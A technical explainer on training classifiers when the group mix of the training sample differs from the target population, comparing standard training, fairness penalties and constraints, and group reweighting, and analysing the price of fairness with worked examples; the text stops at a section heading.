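# When a fairness penalty beats standard training on a target population with a different group mix, and what the price of fairness depends on

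## Background: training on a sample that does not match the population served

A classifier is a rule that takes the recorded features of a case, such as a loan applicant's income and debts, and returns a label, such as "will repay" or "will default". Developers usually gather past cases whose outcomes they know, pick a family of candidate rules, and have a computer search that family for a rule that makes few mistakes on those cases. They then apply the chosen rule to other people, and the mix of groups among them may differ from the mix in the past cases. For example, women might make up a tenth of the past cases and half of the future ones.

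Researchers in fair machine learning often require that the learned rule also treat groups alike in some measurable respect. This requirement usually lowers accuracy on data that resemble the training sample, but it sometimes raises accuracy on the population the rule will serve.

### Loss, risk and the 900/100 sample

A loss function scores a single prediction. The simplest one gives 1 to a wrong label and 0 to a right one, so the average loss is the error rate. Training software mostly minimises a smoother substitute, such as log loss, which also penalises misplaced confidence, but the example below uses only the error rate. A model's risk is its expected loss on a population. Computing it exactly would require the whole population, so developers average the loss over the records they have. Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, predictions, and actions*, define empirical risk minimisation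 (ERM) as finding the predictor, within a given family of functions, that minimises this average. From here on, ERM means training of this kind with no fairness term.

Take a training file of 1,000 records, 900 from group 0 and 100 from group 1, and a target population that is half group 0 and half group 1. The training share of group 1, π_tr, is 0.1, and its target share, π_tgt, is 0.5. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fix Representation (Optimally) Before Fairness*, use the same two shares in a synthetic experiment. Write R0 for a model's expected loss within group 0 and R1 for its expected loss within group 1. Its target risk is then a weighted average of the two group risks:

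target risk = (1 − π_tgt) R0 + π_tgt R1 = 0.5 R0 + 0.5 R1

ERM works on a different average. The sum of the 1,000 losses splits into 900 losses from group 0 and 100 from group 1, and dividing by 1,000 leaves, apart from sampling noise,

sample risk = (1 − π_tr) R0 + π_tr R1 = 0.9 R0 + 0.1 R1

The weights 0.9 and 0.1 reflect who happened to be in the training sample rather than a deliberate choice. Two hypothetical models show the effect these weights can have.

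| Model | R0 | R1 | Sample risk | Target risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.130 | 0.250 |
| B | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.146 | 0.170 |

On the training file, where group 1 makes up a tenth of the data, model A makes 90 + 40 = 130 mistakes and model B makes 126 + 20 = 146, so ERM returns A. On 1,000 people from the target population, A makes 50 + 200 = 250 mistakes and B makes 70 + 100 = 170. Model B is 4 percentage points less accurate than A in group 0 and 20 points more accurate in group 1, so it makes fewer mistakes overall when group 1 makes up more than a sixth of the population.

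With two groups, the change in a given model's risk between sample and target equals the change in group 1's share times the gap R1 − R0, as Kim, Jo and Chae (2026) show in *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift*. The change is 0.4 × 0.30 = 0.12 for model A and 0.4 × 0.06 = 0.024 for model B. A model with equal group risks would have the same error rate at any mix, though that rate could be high.

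Large recent models are also affected. Kim and colleagues simulated four groups, two with 45% of the training data each and two with 5% each, and tested on data with 25% from each group. The two majority groups together made up 90% of the training data and 50% of the test data, the same shift as in the example. TabPFN-3, a large pretrained model for tabular data, reached a mean accuracy of about 66% across the groups but only about 31% in the worst one.

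### What changes and what stays fixed

The calculation takes for granted that R0 and R1 are the same numbers in the sample and in the target. Subpopulation shift is the usual assumption that secures this: the proportions of the groups change between training and target, while the data inside each group keep their distribution. With X for the features, Y for the true label and A for the group, Asiaee and Aryan write it as

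P_tr(X, Y | A = a) = P_tgt(X, Y | A = a) for a = 0 and a = 1,

and leave only P(A) free to move. They give the example of a healthcare risk model built on data from academic medical centres, where a minority group makes up 10% of the records, for use in a region where it makes up 30%. Maity, Mukherjee and colleagues (2020), in *Does enforcing fairness mitigate biases caused by subpopulation shift?*, ask for slightly less. They require only that the expected loss inside each group stay the same, for every model under consideration, and the two formulas above need no more than that.

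*Change is Hard* (2023), by Yang, Zhang and colleagues, defines groups by an attribute, the label or both, so a sample with too few positive cases also counts as subpopulation shift. This report defines groups only by attributes such as sex or race, which distinguishes subpopulation shift from three related concepts.

In label shift, the frequency of the labels, P(Y), changes while the distribution of features within each label, P(X | Y), stays the same. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, imagine a pneumonia detector built in August, when 0.1% of the patients in its training data have the disease. In January it flags 5% of patients. Pneumonia is more common in January but looks the same on an X-ray in both months.

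Covariate shift is a change in P(X) with P(Y | X) fixed. For example, a clinic might start to see more patients with shadows on the lung, while a given shadow means pneumonia exactly as often as before. This assumption can easily fail. Lipton and colleagues point out that if cough were the only feature, an epidemic could sharply raise the chance that a cough means pneumonia.

Label errors are a separate problem, since they can occur even when the sample's group proportions match the population's. Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, describe a résumé-scoring system that learns from the past scores of a biased hiring manager. Good candidates from one group are labeled as bad, and no choice of group weights corrects those labels.

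Subpopulation shift can resemble covariate shift or label shift. Suppose that, at some value of X equally common in both groups, 20% of group 0 and 80% of group 1 are positive. Then 26% of such cases are positive in the 900/100 sample and 50% in the target. For a classifier without access to the group, P(Y | X) therefore changes, which covariate shift rules out. If the classifier has the group as a feature, the shift is a covariate shift, because P(Y | X, A) is the same in the sample and the target. The overall frequency of positive labels may also change if the groups differ in their base rates (the fraction of a group whose true label is positive). Even then, reweighting by label would not correct the shift in general, because the mix of groups within each label has also changed.

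### Four fairness criteria on one table

Saying that a model treats groups alike requires choosing which quantity should be equal across them. The counts below split model B's 146 mistakes on the training file by true outcome. The base rates are 50% in group 0 and 20% in group 1.

| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Records | 900 | 100 |
| Truly positive | 450 | 20 |
| Truly positive, predicted positive | 405 | 18 |
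| Truly negative | 450 | 80 |
| Truly negative, predicted positive | 81 | 18 |
| Mistakes | 126 | 20 |

Demographic parity requires every group to receive positive predictions at the same rate. Model B gives them to 486 of 900 people in group 0 (54%) and 36 of 100 in group 1 (36%), a gap of 18 percentage points. In *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018) liken demographic parity to a stronger version of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's "four-fifths rule". Under that rule, each group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's. Model B would fail this test too, because group 1's rate is only two thirds of group 0's.

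Equal opportunity requires the same true positive rate in every group, so it depends only on people whose true label is positive. In lending, this means that people who would repay have the same chance of getting the loan, whichever group they belong to. Model B meets this criterion because its true positive rate is 90% in both groups (405 of 450 and 18 of 20). Equalised odds also requires equal false positive rates, and model B fails that requirement, with 81 of 450 (18%) against 18 of 80 (22.5%). *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) introduced both criteria.

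Risk parity requires every group to have the same expected loss. Model B's group risks are 14% and 20%, so it violates risk parity. According to Maity and colleagues, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology applies this criterion when it compares the error rates of face recognition systems on Black and white people.

When base rates differ, a classifier can satisfy some of the criteria and fail others. A perfect classifier would label 50% of group 0 and 20% of group 1 positive, which satisfies equal opportunity, equalised odds and risk parity but misses demographic parity by 30 points. This is one of two objections that Hardt and colleagues raise to demographic parity. The other is that a lender could satisfy it by accepting qualified applicants from one group and unqualified ones from the other, as long as the percentages match. They think this can easily happen when one group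 has little training data. Equalised odds does not guarantee risk parity either. If model B's false positive rate in group 1 fell to 18%, equalised odds would hold, but the group risks would be 14% and 16.4%, because model B errs more often on negatives and negatives make up a larger share of group 1.

None of these criteria guarantees a useful model. A classifier that rejects everyone satisfies demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalised odds, but gets 470 of the 1,000 records wrong. Developers therefore combine a fairness criterion with the training loss.

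All four criteria compare rates computed within each group, so they do not depend on group sizes. Under subpopulation shift, a model that satisfies one of them on the training distribution also satisfies it on the target, though its risk can still change a great deal, as model A's does. The rates are hard to estimate precisely when a group has few records. With 20 positives in group 1, changing one prediction among them moves the estimated true positive rate by 5 percentage points.

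### Constraint and penalty

There are two common ways to combine a criterion with the loss. A fairness constraint sets a limit on the gap between the groups, and training looks for

the lowest sample risk among models whose gap is at most ε.

A fairness penalty sets no limit. It adds the gap to the quantity that training minimises, multiplied by a strength κ:

sample risk + κ × gap.

The gap in group risks is 0.30 for model A and 0.06 for model B. A constraint that caps the gap at ε = 0.10 excludes A and allows B. If training instead adds a penalty of κ times the gap, the objective is 0.130 + 0.30κ for A and 0.146 + 0.06κ for B, so training selects A when κ is below 1/15 and B when κ is above it.

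With only these two models, for any limit on the gap that allows B but excludes A, some κ selects the same model. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, explain that in convex problems the right coefficient lets a penalty recover the solution of the constrained problem, but in other problems there may be no such coefficient. Suppose a third model, C, has group risks of 0.13 and 0.28, and so a sample risk of 0.145 and a gap of 0.15. A constraint with ε = 0.20 selects C, which has a slightly lower sample risk than B. No value of κ selects C, because C scores better than A only if κ is above 0.1, and better than B only if κ is below about 0.011. As κ rises, training switches directly from A to B.

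Even when a suitable penalty coefficient κ exists, developers have to search for it, because κ sets the trade-off between loss and the fairness gap and determines the gap only indirectly. Ramirez and colleagues required a classifier's average predicted probability for one class to be at least 70%, and none of the penalty coefficients they tried produced that level. They also worry about accountability, because a team required to keep the fairness gap at zero could quietly relax that requirement by lowering the coefficient, and the change would look like routine tuning. These objections are serious when the gap is a requirement, but much weaker when a developer adds the fairness term only to reduce errors on the target population and can judge κ by those errors.

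Neither a fairness constraint nor a fairness penalty can achieve a lower sample risk than ERM. A constraint only removes models from the search, so the lowest sample risk among the remaining models is at least as high as before. A penalty may lead training to a different model, but no model has a lower sample risk than the ERM model, which minimises it. Blum and Stangl explain in general terms how a fairness term can still make a classifier more accurate. They note that a constraint typically worsens the solution of an optimisation problem, but if the objective is skewed because the data are corrupted or come from the wrong distribution, the constraint may keep the search from settling on a poor solution.

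In the example, moving from A to B raises the sample risk from 0.130 to 0.146 and lowers the target risk from 0.250 to 0.170. If the target population were also nine tenths group 0, the same move would raise the target risk by 1.6 percentage points. A fairness constraint on the correct objective cannot lower its minimum, and the amount by which it raises the minimum is the price of fairness. Any gain must therefore come from a fault in the objective, such as faulty labels or the noise in only 100 records from group 1. In this example the weights are wrong, because the developer minimised 0.9 R0 + 0.1 R1 when the target risk is 0.5 R0 + 0.5 R1.

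## What standard training loses when group proportions change

The direct remedy for wrong weights is to choose other weights. Asiaee and Aryan analyse training that gives group 1 a weight λ of the developer's choosing, whatever its share of the records. With R̂0 and R̂1 for the average losses on the group 0 and group 1 records, such training minimises

(1 − λ) R̂0 + λ R̂1 + r.

The last term, r, is a regulariser. It grows with the size of the model's parameters and so discourages extreme values. Setting λ = π_tr gives ERM with a regulariser added. Setting λ = π_tgt gives importance weighting, in which the groups count in their target proportions. For the 900/100 file that means λ = 0.5, and each record from group 1 then counts as much as nine from group 0.

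Mismatch loss is the extra target risk that comes from training on the wrong mix, even with unlimited data. If A and B are the only models available, training selects B once λ exceeds 1/6. The mismatch loss is therefore 0.08 at ERM's weight of λ = 0.1 and zero at any weight above 1/6. In a family with a continuum of models, such as logistic regression, the loss changes smoothly with λ. Asiaee and Aryan derive an upper bound on the mismatch loss and another on the extra risk from having few records.

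Importance weighting by group share is easy to confuse with Kamiran and Calders' popular method, which developers also call reweighting. *Reweighting is not Harmless* (2026) explains that their weights make group and outcome independent in the weighted data, which amounts to a demographic parity intervention. In the 900/100 file, where 50% of group 0 and 20% of group 1 are positive, the method would multiply the weight of each positive record in group 1 by 2.35 and each negative one by about 0.66. Group 1 would then be 47% positive by weight, like the file as a whole, but would still carry only a tenth of the total weight. The method therefore doesn't correct the group mix, and it changes the outcome rates within each group, which were correct under subpopulation shift.

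### A bound on the mismatch loss

Write θ for the model's parameters, such as the coefficients of a logistic regression, and

F_λ(θ) = (1 − λ) R0(θ) + λ R1(θ) + r(θ)

for the training objective with unlimited data. Let θ_λ be the parameters that minimise it, and θ_tgt the parameters that minimise it when λ = π_tgt. The derivation finds how far apart θ_λ and θ_tgt can be, and then how much that distance can cost.

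At the minimum of a smooth function the gradient, the vector of its slopes in each parameter, is zero. The target objective therefore has zero gradient at θ_tgt. Changing the weight from π_tgt to λ adds (λ − π_tgt)(R1 − R0) to the objective, so the gradient of F_λ at θ_tgt is

(λ − π_tgt)(∇R1 − ∇R0),

where ∇ stands for the gradient. Asiaee and Aryan write G for the length of ∇R1 − ∇R0 at θ_tgt. G is large when a small change in the parameters would help one group a great deal at the other's expense.

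Two assumptions turn this slope into a loss. The first concerns the least curvature the objective can have. The loss is convex and the regulariser is μ-strongly convex, which means that it curves upward at least as fast as the parabola μ‖θ‖²/2. The whole objective is then a bowl with a minimum steepness, and a point where the slope is small must be close to the bottom. In numbers, the distance to the minimum is at most the length of the gradient divided by μ:

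‖θ_λ − θ_tgt‖ ≤ |λ − π_tgt| G / μ.

The other assumption, smoothness, caps the curvature at β. Moving a distance D away from the minimum then raises the objective by at most βD²/2. Substituting the distance gives

mismatch loss ≤ C_bias (λ − π_tgt)², with C_bias = βG²/(2μ²).

The bound is proportional to the square of the distance between λ and the target share, so halving that distance cuts the bound to a quarter. In the example, moving λ from 0.1 to 0.3 has this effect.

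The proof bounds the rise in target risk plus regulariser, which can differ from the rise in target risk alone when the regulariser is strong. It also requires a smooth convex loss, such as log loss, so it does not cover the error rate. The constants can be very large. For logistic regression on feature vectors no longer than B, with a regulariser of strength ρ, Asiaee and Aryan give μ = ρ and β ≤ B²/4. With B = 1, ρ = 0.01 and a modest G of 0.1, the bound at λ = 0.1 is 12.5 × 0.16 = 2, while a model that gives every case a probability of one half has a log loss of only 0.69. The bound is therefore useful for seeing how the rise depends on λ and G, but it gives almost no useful information about the size of the rise.

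### When the wrong mix costs nothing

If G = 0, the gradient of F_λ at θ_tgt is zero for every λ. Training then produces the same model for any weights λ, so there is no mismatch loss.

Mismatch loss is zero when the same rule is best for both groups. The group risks may still differ, because outcomes in one group may be harder to predict. Suppose the shared best rule has R0 = 0.10 and R1 = 0.30. Its risk rises from 0.12 on the 900/100 sample to 0.20 on the target, but no choice of weights would lower the target risk. A rise in risk between sample and target is therefore no evidence of mismatch loss. G depends on the direction in which each group's loss slopes, not on the level of the losses.

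Standard training also loses nothing when the model can learn a separate rule for each group. If the group is among the features and the model is flexible enough, one set of parameters affects only R0 and another only R1. The same parameters then minimise R1 whether its weight is 0.1 or 0.5. The regulariser is an exception, because it counts for more relative to the loss of a group with a small weight and so pulls that group's parameters closer to zero. This effect is small when the regulariser is weak and there is plenty of data.

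*When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (2025) reports a similar effect in large networks. Its experiments, on three datasets and architectures, varied a subgroup's share of the data used to fine-tune a pretrained network. The share mattered more when the network's internal representations of same-label cases from the two subgroups were further apart. When the representations roughly coincided, accuracy on a subgroup stayed constant whether it supplied all of the fine-tuning data or none.

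If G = 0, the labels are correct, and data are plentiful, then ERM already achieves the lowest target risk that the family allows. A fairness penalty can at best match it, because there is no mismatch loss to recover.

### What reweighting costs

When G is above zero and data are unlimited, importance weighting is the right choice. With 1,000 records, it has the drawback of making the model depend heavily on 100 of them.

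Asiaee and Aryan measure this dependence with a stability argument. They treat the records within each group as independent draws from that group, and they assume that changing the parameters by a distance D changes the loss on any record by at most LD. Now replace one record, whose weight is w, with a fresh one. The gradient of the objective changes by at most 2Lw, so the fitted parameters move by at most 2Lw/μ, and the loss on any record changes by at most 2L²w/μ. Weighting these changes by w and adding them up over the file gives a limit on how much worse the model does on fresh data than on its own training records:

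(2L²/μ) × (sum of the squared weights).

The n1 records of group 1 have weight λ/n1 each and the n0 records of group 0 have weight (1 − λ)/n0 each, so the sum of squares is λ²/n1 + (1 − λ)²/n0. Strong convexity and smoothness convert the result into target risk, which multiplies it by β/μ. The variance term is therefore

C_var (λ²/n1 + (1 − λ)²/n0), with C_var = 2βL²/μ².

At ERM's weight of 0.1, the factor in brackets is 0.01/100 + 0.81/900 = 0.0010, the same as for 1,000 equally weighted records. At λ = 0.5, it is 0.25/100 + 0.25/900, or about 0.0028, the same as for 360 equally weighted records. The 100 records of group 1 account for nine tenths of this larger factor. Importance weighting removes the mismatch loss but, by this measure, loses the equivalent of 640 records.

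Adding the two terms gives Asiaee and Aryan's bound on the extra target risk. Their proof drops a term at this step because it treats θ_λ as minimising the target objective, which is true only at λ = π_tgt. Bounding the whole distance from the fitted parameters to θ_tgt fixes the error and doubles both constants. The best λ doesn't change, because it depends only on the ratio of the constants.

### The shrinkage weight

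This trade-off was known before anyone applied it to fairness. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Importance Weighting in the Presence of Sub-population Shifts*, worked it out for linear regression, and Asiaee and Aryan credit them for it. In their example the outcome is a number, the d features have the same slopes in both groups, and only the intercepts, a0 and a1, differ. The noise has variance σ². A developer fits one line to both groups by weighted least squares. For large samples, the expected squared error on the target is approximately

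σ² + π_tgt(1 − π_tgt)(a1 − a0)² + (a1 − a0)²(λ − π_tgt)² + σ²(d + 1)(λ²/n1 + (1 − λ)²/n0),

after a rearrangement of their bias term. The first two terms do not depend on λ. They are the noise and the cost of using one intercept for two groups. The other two have the same form as Asiaee and Aryan's bound, with C_bias = (a1 − a0)² and C_var = σ²(d + 1). Here they approximate the error itself, so the trade-off is more than a product of loose inequalities. The example also illustrates the previous point about separate rules. If the developer added the group as a feature, the model could fit both intercepts, and the mismatch loss would disappear.

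To find the best weight, rewrite the variance factor as

λ²/n1 + (1 − λ)²/n0 = 1/n + (1/n0 + 1/n1)(λ − π_tr)².

It is lowest at the training share, whereas the mismatch term is lowest at the target share. Let a = C_bias and b = C_var(1/n0 + 1/n1). Minimising a(λ − π_tgt)² + b(λ − π_tr)² gives

λ* = (1 − γ) π_tgt + γ π_tr, with γ = b/(a + b).

This is shrinkage weighting. The best weight lies between the training and target shares, closer to the training share when the minority group is small or the groups are alike. If G = 0, then a = 0, γ = 1, and plain ERM is best.

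Suppose the ratio C_var/C_bias is 30. Holstege and colleagues' regression has this ratio when there are 29 features, the noise variance is 1 and the intercepts differ by 1. In Asiaee and Aryan's bound, the ratio is 4L²/G², so a ratio of 30 means G is about 0.37L. G can be at most 2L. For the 900/100 file, b/a = 30 × (1/900 + 1/100) = 1/3, which gives γ = 0.25 and λ* = 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.4. The table shows the two parts of the regression's error.

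| Weight λ | Equivalent number of records | Mismatch loss | Variance term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (ERM) | 1,000 | 0.160 | 0.030 | 0.190 |
| 0.4 (shrinkage) | 500 | 0.010 | 0.060 | 0.070 |
| 0.5 (importance weighting) | 360 | 0 | 0.083 | 0.083 |

Most of the improvement comes from moving away from the weight ERM uses. Importance weighting lowers the error by 0.107, and shrinkage lowers it by only another 0.013. The error also includes a fixed 1.25 that no choice of λ can reduce. With ten times as many records in the same proportions, γ would fall to about 0.03 and λ* would rise to 0.49, so shrinkage would add almost no further improvement.

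ERM can also beat importance weighting. This happens when γ is above one half, which in the 900/100 regression requires more than 89 features. For given group sizes, a target share further from the training share makes the choice between the two methods matter more, but doesn't change which is better.

Nobody knows G or the other constants in a real problem, so Asiaee and Aryan recommend choosing γ by cross-validation. The developer tries values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and keeps the one with the lowest target-weighted loss on held-out records. This is sensible, but the choice is noisy when a group has few records, which is also when shrinkage is attractive. With 100 records from group 1 and five folds, only 20 records determine half of each fold's score.

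### The synthetic test

Asiaee and Aryan tested the prediction on artificial data with 2,000 records, 50 features and the same two shares as in the 900/100 example. They gave the groups different rules so that G would be above zero. A high value of the second feature makes a positive label more likely in group 0 and less likely in group 1. The first feature raises the chance of a positive label in both groups, but twice as strongly in group 1. Because the slopes differ as well as the levels, adding the group as a feature would not have been enough to remove the conflict.

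Log loss on the target population followed a U-shaped curve as λ varied, with its lowest point near λ = 0.30. The experiment used 20 random seeds.

| Training | λ | Mean log loss | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shrinkage | 0.30 | 0.542 | 0.041 |
| ERM | 0.10 | 0.551 | 0.036 |
| Importance weighting | 0.50 | 0.556 | 0.048 |

The order fits the theory, and so does the gap between ERM and importance weighting. The best weight of 0.30 is halfway between the shares, so γ = 0.5. At that value the two methods should do equally well, and they came out 0.005 apart.

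The spread across seeds is too wide to confirm any of this. With 20 seeds and standard deviations near 0.04, each mean has a standard error of about 0.01. Shrinkage leads ERM by 0.009 and importance weighting by 0.014. If the runs were independent, the standard errors of those differences would be about 0.012 and 0.014, so both leads are within ordinary chance variation. If all three methods used the same 20 samples, they would share much of the spread, and a seed-by-seed comparison could be far more precise, but Asiaee and Aryan report only the separate means and standard deviations. Also, 0.30 is the lowest point of the measured curve, and the lowest measured value on a noisy curve tends to be below the true value at that point.

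The test does not settle whether shrinkage helps, but it makes a large benefit unlikely, since even a generous reading of the errors puts the advantage over ERM at about 0.03. It also gives no reason to think that importance weighting beats ERM in this setting, even though the group sizes differ ninefold and the rules were designed to conflict.

### Weighting in large neural networks

The derivation assumes that the objective has a single minimum, which moves when λ changes. Large neural networks often break this assumption because they can fit every training record. If R̂0 and R̂1 can both reach zero at once, the same parameters minimise every weighted average of them. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, show that the weights then change the course of training but not its end point. They trained a small network on images of four digits, two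 with 100 examples each and two with 10. Under the ordinary loss, the network separated the two common digits by step 40 and the two rare ones only at step 183. With weights that favoured the rare digits, it had improved evenly on all four by step 70. The digits are classes rather than demographic groups, but the zero-loss argument applies to both. A developer who reweights such a network has to stop early or regularise for the weights to have much effect.

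Another option is to keep the network fixed and retrain only its last layer, which amounts to fitting a logistic regression on features the network has learned. Holstege and colleagues did this with two standard networks, ResNet50 for images and BERT for text. They compared the usual weights with weights tuned on held-out data, for five methods on three datasets. Tuning improved the target accuracy measure in 12 of the 15 cases at the 10% significance level, and in 8 at the 5% level. For plain importance weighting, average accuracy across groups rose from 90.9% to 92.0% on Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures with 4,795 training images and only 56 in the smallest group. It rose from 90.5% to 90.7% on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs with 162,770 training images. The variance term predicts this pattern, and the evidence is better than that from the synthetic test because each comparison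 was paired. However, the individual results are rough because each case had only five runs.

Fewer records do not always call for a smaller minority weight. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, also studied last-layer retraining, but they sought the lowest error on whichever class did worst. For a rare class with share π and a ratio δ of features to records, they derived the weight

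(1 − π)/π + ((1 − π)/π − 1) × δ/(2π − δ)

relative to the common class, under a model with normally distributed features and squared loss. The first term is the usual correction, and the rest is always positive when the class is rare and δ is below 2π. With a share of 20% and one feature for every five records, the usual weight is 4 and theirs is 7. Once δ reaches 2π, no finite weight makes the two error rates equal. Their result does not contradict shrinkage, because protecting the worst-off class is a different aim from minimising average loss on a known target. A developer who borrows a weighting rule does need to check which of the two it serves.

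When the aim is average accuracy, the exact weight given to each group may matter little. In *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026) calculated how a simple classifier would perform on a balanced test population after training on each of about 118,000 different mixes of four groups. The balanced mix gave an accuracy of 0.921, and a tenth of the mixes gave more than 0.918. They then trained ResNet50 and BERT on 343 mixes for each of four datasets and again found many unbalanced mixes that did as well as the balanced one, some slightly better. We would expect this if the loss from a mismatch grows with the square of the distance between the training and target mixes, since such a curve is flat near its minimum.

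The newest models for tabular data have no λ to set. TabPFN-3, which did badly on its worst group in the simulation by Kim and colleagues, takes the training data as context and predicts by a weighted vote of the labels in it. For a typical majority-group case, 97% of the voting weight went to records from the same group. For a typical minority case, only 23% did, so other groups largely determined the prediction. Kim and colleagues retrained 8,320 of the model's parameters, about 0.016%, to lower the worst group's loss, using groups estimated by clustering. The share of the vote from a case's own group then rose to 56% for minority cases and fell to 64% for majority cases.

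## The price of fairness and what it depends on

Reweighting can remove the mismatch loss, but a fairness requirement has a cost that remains even when the group weights are correct and data are unlimited. The price of fairness, Δ_fair, is the size of that cost on the target population. For a given family of models and a criterion with a stated tolerance,

Δ_fair = (lowest target risk among models that meet the criterion) − (lowest target risk among all models in the family).

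Δ_fair is never negative, because a constraint can only remove models from the set to choose from. In *The cost of fairness in classification*, Menon and Williamson (2017) study how this difference changes with the level of fairness required. They stress that the difference is a property of the problem, not of the technique a developer uses.

The price of fairness can be zero even when the fairness criterion excludes the model that ERM would choose. A cap of 0.10 on the gap in group risks excludes model A but allows model B, which has the lower target risk, so the price on the target is zero.

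### Costs that are not the price

Researchers often measure the price of fairness by training an ordinary model and a fair one and comparing their test accuracy, but the result depends on how well each training method works. *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* (Sakata and Fukuchi, 2026) compares five methods for demographic parity on four datasets. It summarises each method by its hypervolume, the area that its results cover on a plot of accuracy against the parity gap, where a larger area is better. Averaged over five runs, hypervolume ranged across methods from 0.65 to 0.80 on Adult, a set of US census records used to predict income, and from 0.64 to 0.84 on COMPAS, a set of criminal justice records used to predict reoffending. The best achievable trade-off on a dataset is the same for all five methods, so these differences reflect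 the methods and chance.

The price of fairness can even be negative when it is measured by comparing two trained models. A constraint that replaces ERM's model A with model B lowers the target risk by 8 points, because it recovers the mismatch loss.

The price of fairness also depends on the group mix of the test data. B scores 1.6 points lower than A on data with the training sample's 900/100 mix, but no lower on the target. Developers who test on a held-out part of the training file will therefore measure a price of 1.6 points.

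Small samples can raise the measured price of fairness. In *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025) separate the trade-off that exists when the whole population is known from the extra loss of fitting a model to limited data. A fair model may rely more heavily on the smaller group's records, as importance weighting does, which makes its extra loss larger than an ordinary model's. A comparison of the two fitted models includes that difference in the price of fairness, although more data would remove it.

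### Base rates of 30% and 10%

Suppose the available features determine every label exactly, 30% of group 0 and 10% of group 1 are positive, and the classifier may use the group as an input. A perfect classifier has zero risk, so the price of fairness is the lowest risk of any classifier that meets the criterion.

Demographic parity requires a common rate of positive predictions, q. If q lies between 10% and 30%, the classifier must reject at least 0.3 − q of group 0 wrongly and accept at least q − 0.1 of group 1 wrongly. The lowest target risk at that rate is

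(1 − π_tgt)(0.3 − q) + π_tgt (q − 0.1).

Rates outside this range only add mistakes. The expression is a straight line in q, so its minimum is at one end. Setting q = 0.3 costs 0.2 π_tgt, and setting q = 0.1 costs 0.2 (1 − π_tgt). The price is therefore

Δ_fair = 0.2 × min(π_tgt, 1 − π_tgt).

| Group 1's share of the target | Cheapest common rate | Price of demographic parity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 30% | 2 points |
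| 0.3 | 30% | 6 points |
| 0.5 | any from 10% to 30% | 10 points |
| 0.9 | 10% | 2 points |

Equal opportunity and equalised odds cost nothing at any mix, because a perfect classifier satisfies both.

When group 1 is a tenth of the population, the most accurate way to satisfy demographic parity is to make no mistakes on group 0 and mislabel a fifth of group 1. The price of fairness is low in this case because all the errors fall on the smaller group.

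A developer who computed the price on the 900/100 mix would get 2 points, but the price on an evenly split target is 10. With models A and B, the figure from the training mix was too high, not too low, so no general correction factor exists and the developer must compute the price on the target mix. Under subpopulation shift this is not hard in principle, because the same models meet the criterion on both mixes. The developer only has to change the weights on the group risks and search for both minima again. A figure such as the 4.6-point price reported for Adult is therefore incomplete without its group mix.

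### When labels are uncertain

Features rarely determine labels exactly. Xian, Yin and Zhao (2022), in *Fair and Optimal Classification via Post-Processing*, found the lowest error possible under demographic parity in the general case, where they need not. Their result covers any number of groups and classes, and applies to classifiers that may use group membership and make some choices at random. It uses a distance between distributions, which is easiest to picture with two classes.

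Each person has a score s, the true probability that someone in their group with their features is positive. Labelling this person positive (1) is wrong with probability 1 − s, and labelling them negative (0) is wrong with probability s, so the chance of a mistake equals the distance between the score and the label. A classifier can therefore be thought of as moving each score in a group to 0 or 1, and its error rate on that group is the average distance the scores move.

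The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest average distance that probability mass must move to turn the first into the second. If a fraction q of a group must receive positive labels, the lowest possible error in that group is the Wasserstein distance from the distribution of its scores to one with a fraction q of its mass at 1 and the rest at 0. Labeling the people with the highest scores positive achieves this minimum.

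Demographic parity requires both groups to end with the same two piles. Write W0(q) and W1(q) for the two groups' distances to them. The lowest target risk under demographic parity is then

the minimum over q of (1 − π_tgt) W0(q) + π_tgt W1(q).

The barycentre of a set of distributions is the distribution with the smallest weighted total distance to them, by analogy with a centre of mass. Here the barycentre must have all its probability mass at 0 and 1. The price of fairness is this minimum distance minus the risk when each group can have its own best q. If features determine the labels, all the mass is already at 0 and 1, and the formula reduces to the one for the base-rate example.

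A gap in base rates is neither necessary nor sufficient for a positive price. Keep the base rates of 30% and 10%, but suppose the features are useless, so everyone in group 0 scores 0.3 and everyone in group 1 scores 0.1. The best rule labels everyone negative, which satisfies demographic parity, so the price is zero. Xian and colleagues give a more extreme case, in which everyone in one group is positive and everyone in the other scores 0.5. The base rates are 100% and 50%, but labelling everyone positive is optimal in both groups, so the price is again zero.

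They also describe a case where the price is positive even though both groups have a base rate of one third. In the first group the features determine the label. In the second they carry no information, so everyone's score is one third. The best unconstrained rule labels a third of the first group positive and none of the second. With groups of equal size, its error rate is 1/6. The way to reach demographic parity with the fewest errors is to label a random third of the second group positive, which raises the error rate to 2/9. The price is about 5.6 points, and the people who receive the extra positive labels are no better qualified than the rest of the second group.

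The barycentre formula also determines where the best fair rule sets its cut-offs. Raising q slightly means accepting people whose score is just below the current cut-off s, and each of them changes the expected number of mistakes by 1 − 2s. If scores vary smoothly, the weighted changes in the two groups must cancel at the minimum:

(1 − π_tgt)(1 − 2s0) + π_tgt (1 − 2s1) = 0.

The cut-offs move away from one half in opposite directions, by amounts inversely proportional to the groups' shares. If group 0's cut-off is 0.52, group 1's is 0.32 on the 900/100 mix and 0.48 on an even mix. The best fair classifier for the training mix is still fair on the target, but it is therefore usually no longer the best fair classifier there.

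When the prediction is a number and the loss is squared error, the corresponding price for two groups is π_tgt (1 − π_tgt) times a squared Wasserstein distance between the groups' best predictions. This price is also largest on an even mix, where the factor π_tgt (1 − π_tgt) is 0.25. The factor is 0.09 when group 1 is a tenth of the target.

### A ceiling from constant rules

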